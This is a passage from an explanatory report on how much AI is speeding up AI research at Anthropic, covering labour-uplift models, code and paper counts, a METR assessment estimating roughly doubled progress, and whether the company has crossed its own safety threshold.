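| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

On these assumptions, a staff estimate of 2 is far below the threshold and an estimate of 12 is just above it. If 12 is twice the true gain in value, the overall acceleration is only 1.7.

Cotra estimates, under a range of assumptions, that the required labour uplift is about 4 to 9 when the acceleration begins. She thinks the figure today may be nearer 10, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and each new one takes more work. She notes that this is close to the 12 that staff report. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the required uplift depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. In the formula above, methods have to improve three times as fast. That takes a labour uplift of 9 if labour and experiments matter equally, about 5 if labour has two-thirds of the weight, and 27 if it has one-third.

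### Counting code and papers

Output counts don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what the eightfold rise would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before. In all of his models, the uplift for researchers was above 2, though some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

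A simplified case shows how much depends on them. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding, both before and after AI, and now produces eight times as much code. Her uplift is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8 on old tasks and 0.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 on new ones. If code and her other work combine by METR's square-root rule, her uplift in value is √8 = 2.8. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same purpose, her real output of code has only quadrupled, and her uplift in value is 2. By the formula above, even an uplift of 2.8 would speed up the company's overall progress by only about a third.

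Epoch AI's study of the Codex code tries to account for how difficult the code was to write. Three language models read each of 7,524 merged pull requests and estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the code would need to reproduce it by hand. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided the hours among the days the contributor had worked on the change. For the 41 core contributors, the share of days with more than 24 hours' worth of output rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.0% in the fourth, then to 5.1% and 8.2% in the first two quarters of 2026.

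This measures uplift on new tasks, but its level is very uncertain. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day that counts as 24 hours might be nearer 12. A constant error can't explain why the share rose, but the share could have risen because code became longer without becoming more useful. The measure can also miss work. The estimate was below 12 hours on three-quarters of the days in the latest quarter, but the contributors may have spent much of those days on meetings or on code that isn't public.

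Counts of research papers have similar problems. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting, up from about 800 before. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The programme committee therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes them under the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. These rules probably discouraged some submissions, so the count might otherwise have risen further.

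An evaluator who measured output in papers would conclude that theorists' productivity had roughly doubled. But a paper used to show that somebody understood a problem well enough to explain the solution, and the committee now asks for separate proof of that understanding, so this year's count measures something different from last year's. The count could also understate progress, because a paper that settles a famous question counts the same as a minor one.

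### Extra experiments and the judgement to choose them

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done by hand. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports that staff estimated this was true of 27% of the work they did with Claude. If a researcher's 40-hour week with AI would take 100 hours without it, the uplift on new tasks is 2.5. But if 27 of those 100 hours were for extra work that turned out to be worthless, the other 73 would give an uplift of only 73/40, or about 1.8.

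The extra work may be valuable, though. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more, as Brinsa describes. Most of the skipped ideas were presumably not worth two days, but in research a few successes can make up for many failures. An evaluator could sample the extra experiments and check some months later how many changed what the company did next.

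When experiments are easy to write, choosing which ones to run matters more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this kind of judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI system designs the experiments and draws conclusions from the results, but the same coding agent always runs the experiments, so differences in programming skill don't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

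This matters for Cotra's model, in which the computing power available for experiments limits how much faster labour can speed up progress. If AI also made each experiment 2.3 times as informative for its cost, the labour uplift needed to double overall progress would fall from 9 to 9/2.3, about 4. Eight tasks are too few to establish the 2.3 figure for a company's research. The test also fixes the research question, and choosing the question is a large part of a senior researcher's job. Models did badly on a more open design task that Kinniment and colleagues set.

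### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 staff, to measure the company's progress directly. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

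The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR used it to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
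| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

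Those assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 129. The second gain is 1.9 times the first. If a different assumption about the hardest tasks puts the third model at 121, the second gain is only 1.1 times the first, even though the models gave the same answers.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

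METR also judged that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR admits that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so even a reader with full access might not have reached the same figure.

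METR takes no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### What a rate of progress can and cannot measure

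Measuring the pace of progress avoids several difficulties of measuring researchers' work. METR didn't need a list of the researchers' tasks or an estimate of what each extra experiment was worth. Time spent on dashboards that nobody needs won't improve the next model, so it won't count as progress. METR used the company's own earlier trend as its baseline, so it also didn't have to find researchers willing to work without AI, the problem that spoiled the developer trial by Becker and colleagues.

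However, the benchmarks also depend on a choice of tasks. Most of their problems are well specified and have answers that a program or a grader can check, and METR considers the link to wider ability uncertain. If half of the ability that matters is judgement, and judgement is still improving at its old pace, an acceleration of 1.9 on the benchmarks is an overall acceleration of 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.45. Some of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated.

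The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic keeps some of its strongest models for internal use, such as the "Model 2" in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which one could still argue from public models alone. Including the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

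A jump could still account for part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. This was an informal exercise with few data points, but the distinction matters because forecasters should extend a steeper trend into the future but not a jump.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

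Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Progress is about twice as fast, and AI is probably the main cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Whether the policy applies depends on its wording. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone took it from 1 to 1.8. A policy that required AI by itself to double the pace would not apply until the overall pace reached 2.25, with AI's share still at 80%. As Cotra summarises the policy, the overall pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause, so 80% is more than enough.

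Three months earlier, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given how wide METR later found the uncertainty to be, and a reader told only "not yet" would not know how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

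That review came out 16 weeks after July 15. At twice the old pace, as much progress happens in 16 weeks as used to happen in 32. Risk reports therefore go out of date faster when progress speeds up, which is also when they matter most.

Some people accept that progress has accelerated but doubt that AI is the reason. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, so the cause may be the same improvement in training, arriving a year later.

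This would also affect the first condition. The two companies' trends since each accelerated are similar, though Anthropic's is somewhat steeper. If OpenAI's pace since 2024 counts as a sustained rate from before AI contributed much, Anthropic is not close to doubling it. But Anthropic may well have doubled its own earlier pace, if only its own history counts.

METR's finding that causes other than AI were important in late 2025 fits part of this account. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the acceleration to reinforcement learning. But he argues that people who give AI little credit for the acceleration must then accept that research effort produces more progress than they had thought, which is a reason to expect faster progress once AI does more of the research.

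Computer scientist Narayanan, responding to Anthropic's figures on how much research work it delegates to Claude, doubts that automating tasks speeds up progress by much. He says many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet the benefits for users remain unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because of the hard-to-specify work between tasks. METR's approach partly addresses this objection, since it measures the models that the research produces rather than the tasks involved. But benchmark scores can rise without better outcomes for users.

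More data could help decide between these accounts. If coding agents are the main cause, OpenAI's progress should accelerate a second time, since its engineers also use them heavily. A further acceleration at Anthropic would also be hard to explain by a single improvement in training. A steady pace would be less informative, because in Cotra's model AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new rate of progress.

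Anthropic can't wait for all of this before applying its policy, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause. It is harder to decide how sure the company should be that the pace has doubled. If it waited until the whole 95% interval was above 2, and the interval stayed proportionally as wide as METR's, the central estimate would have to reach 2 × 1.9/1.5, or about 2.5. The company would probably have crossed its threshold some time before then. It would be better to act once the central estimate reaches 2, or earlier if the safeguards take months to put in place.
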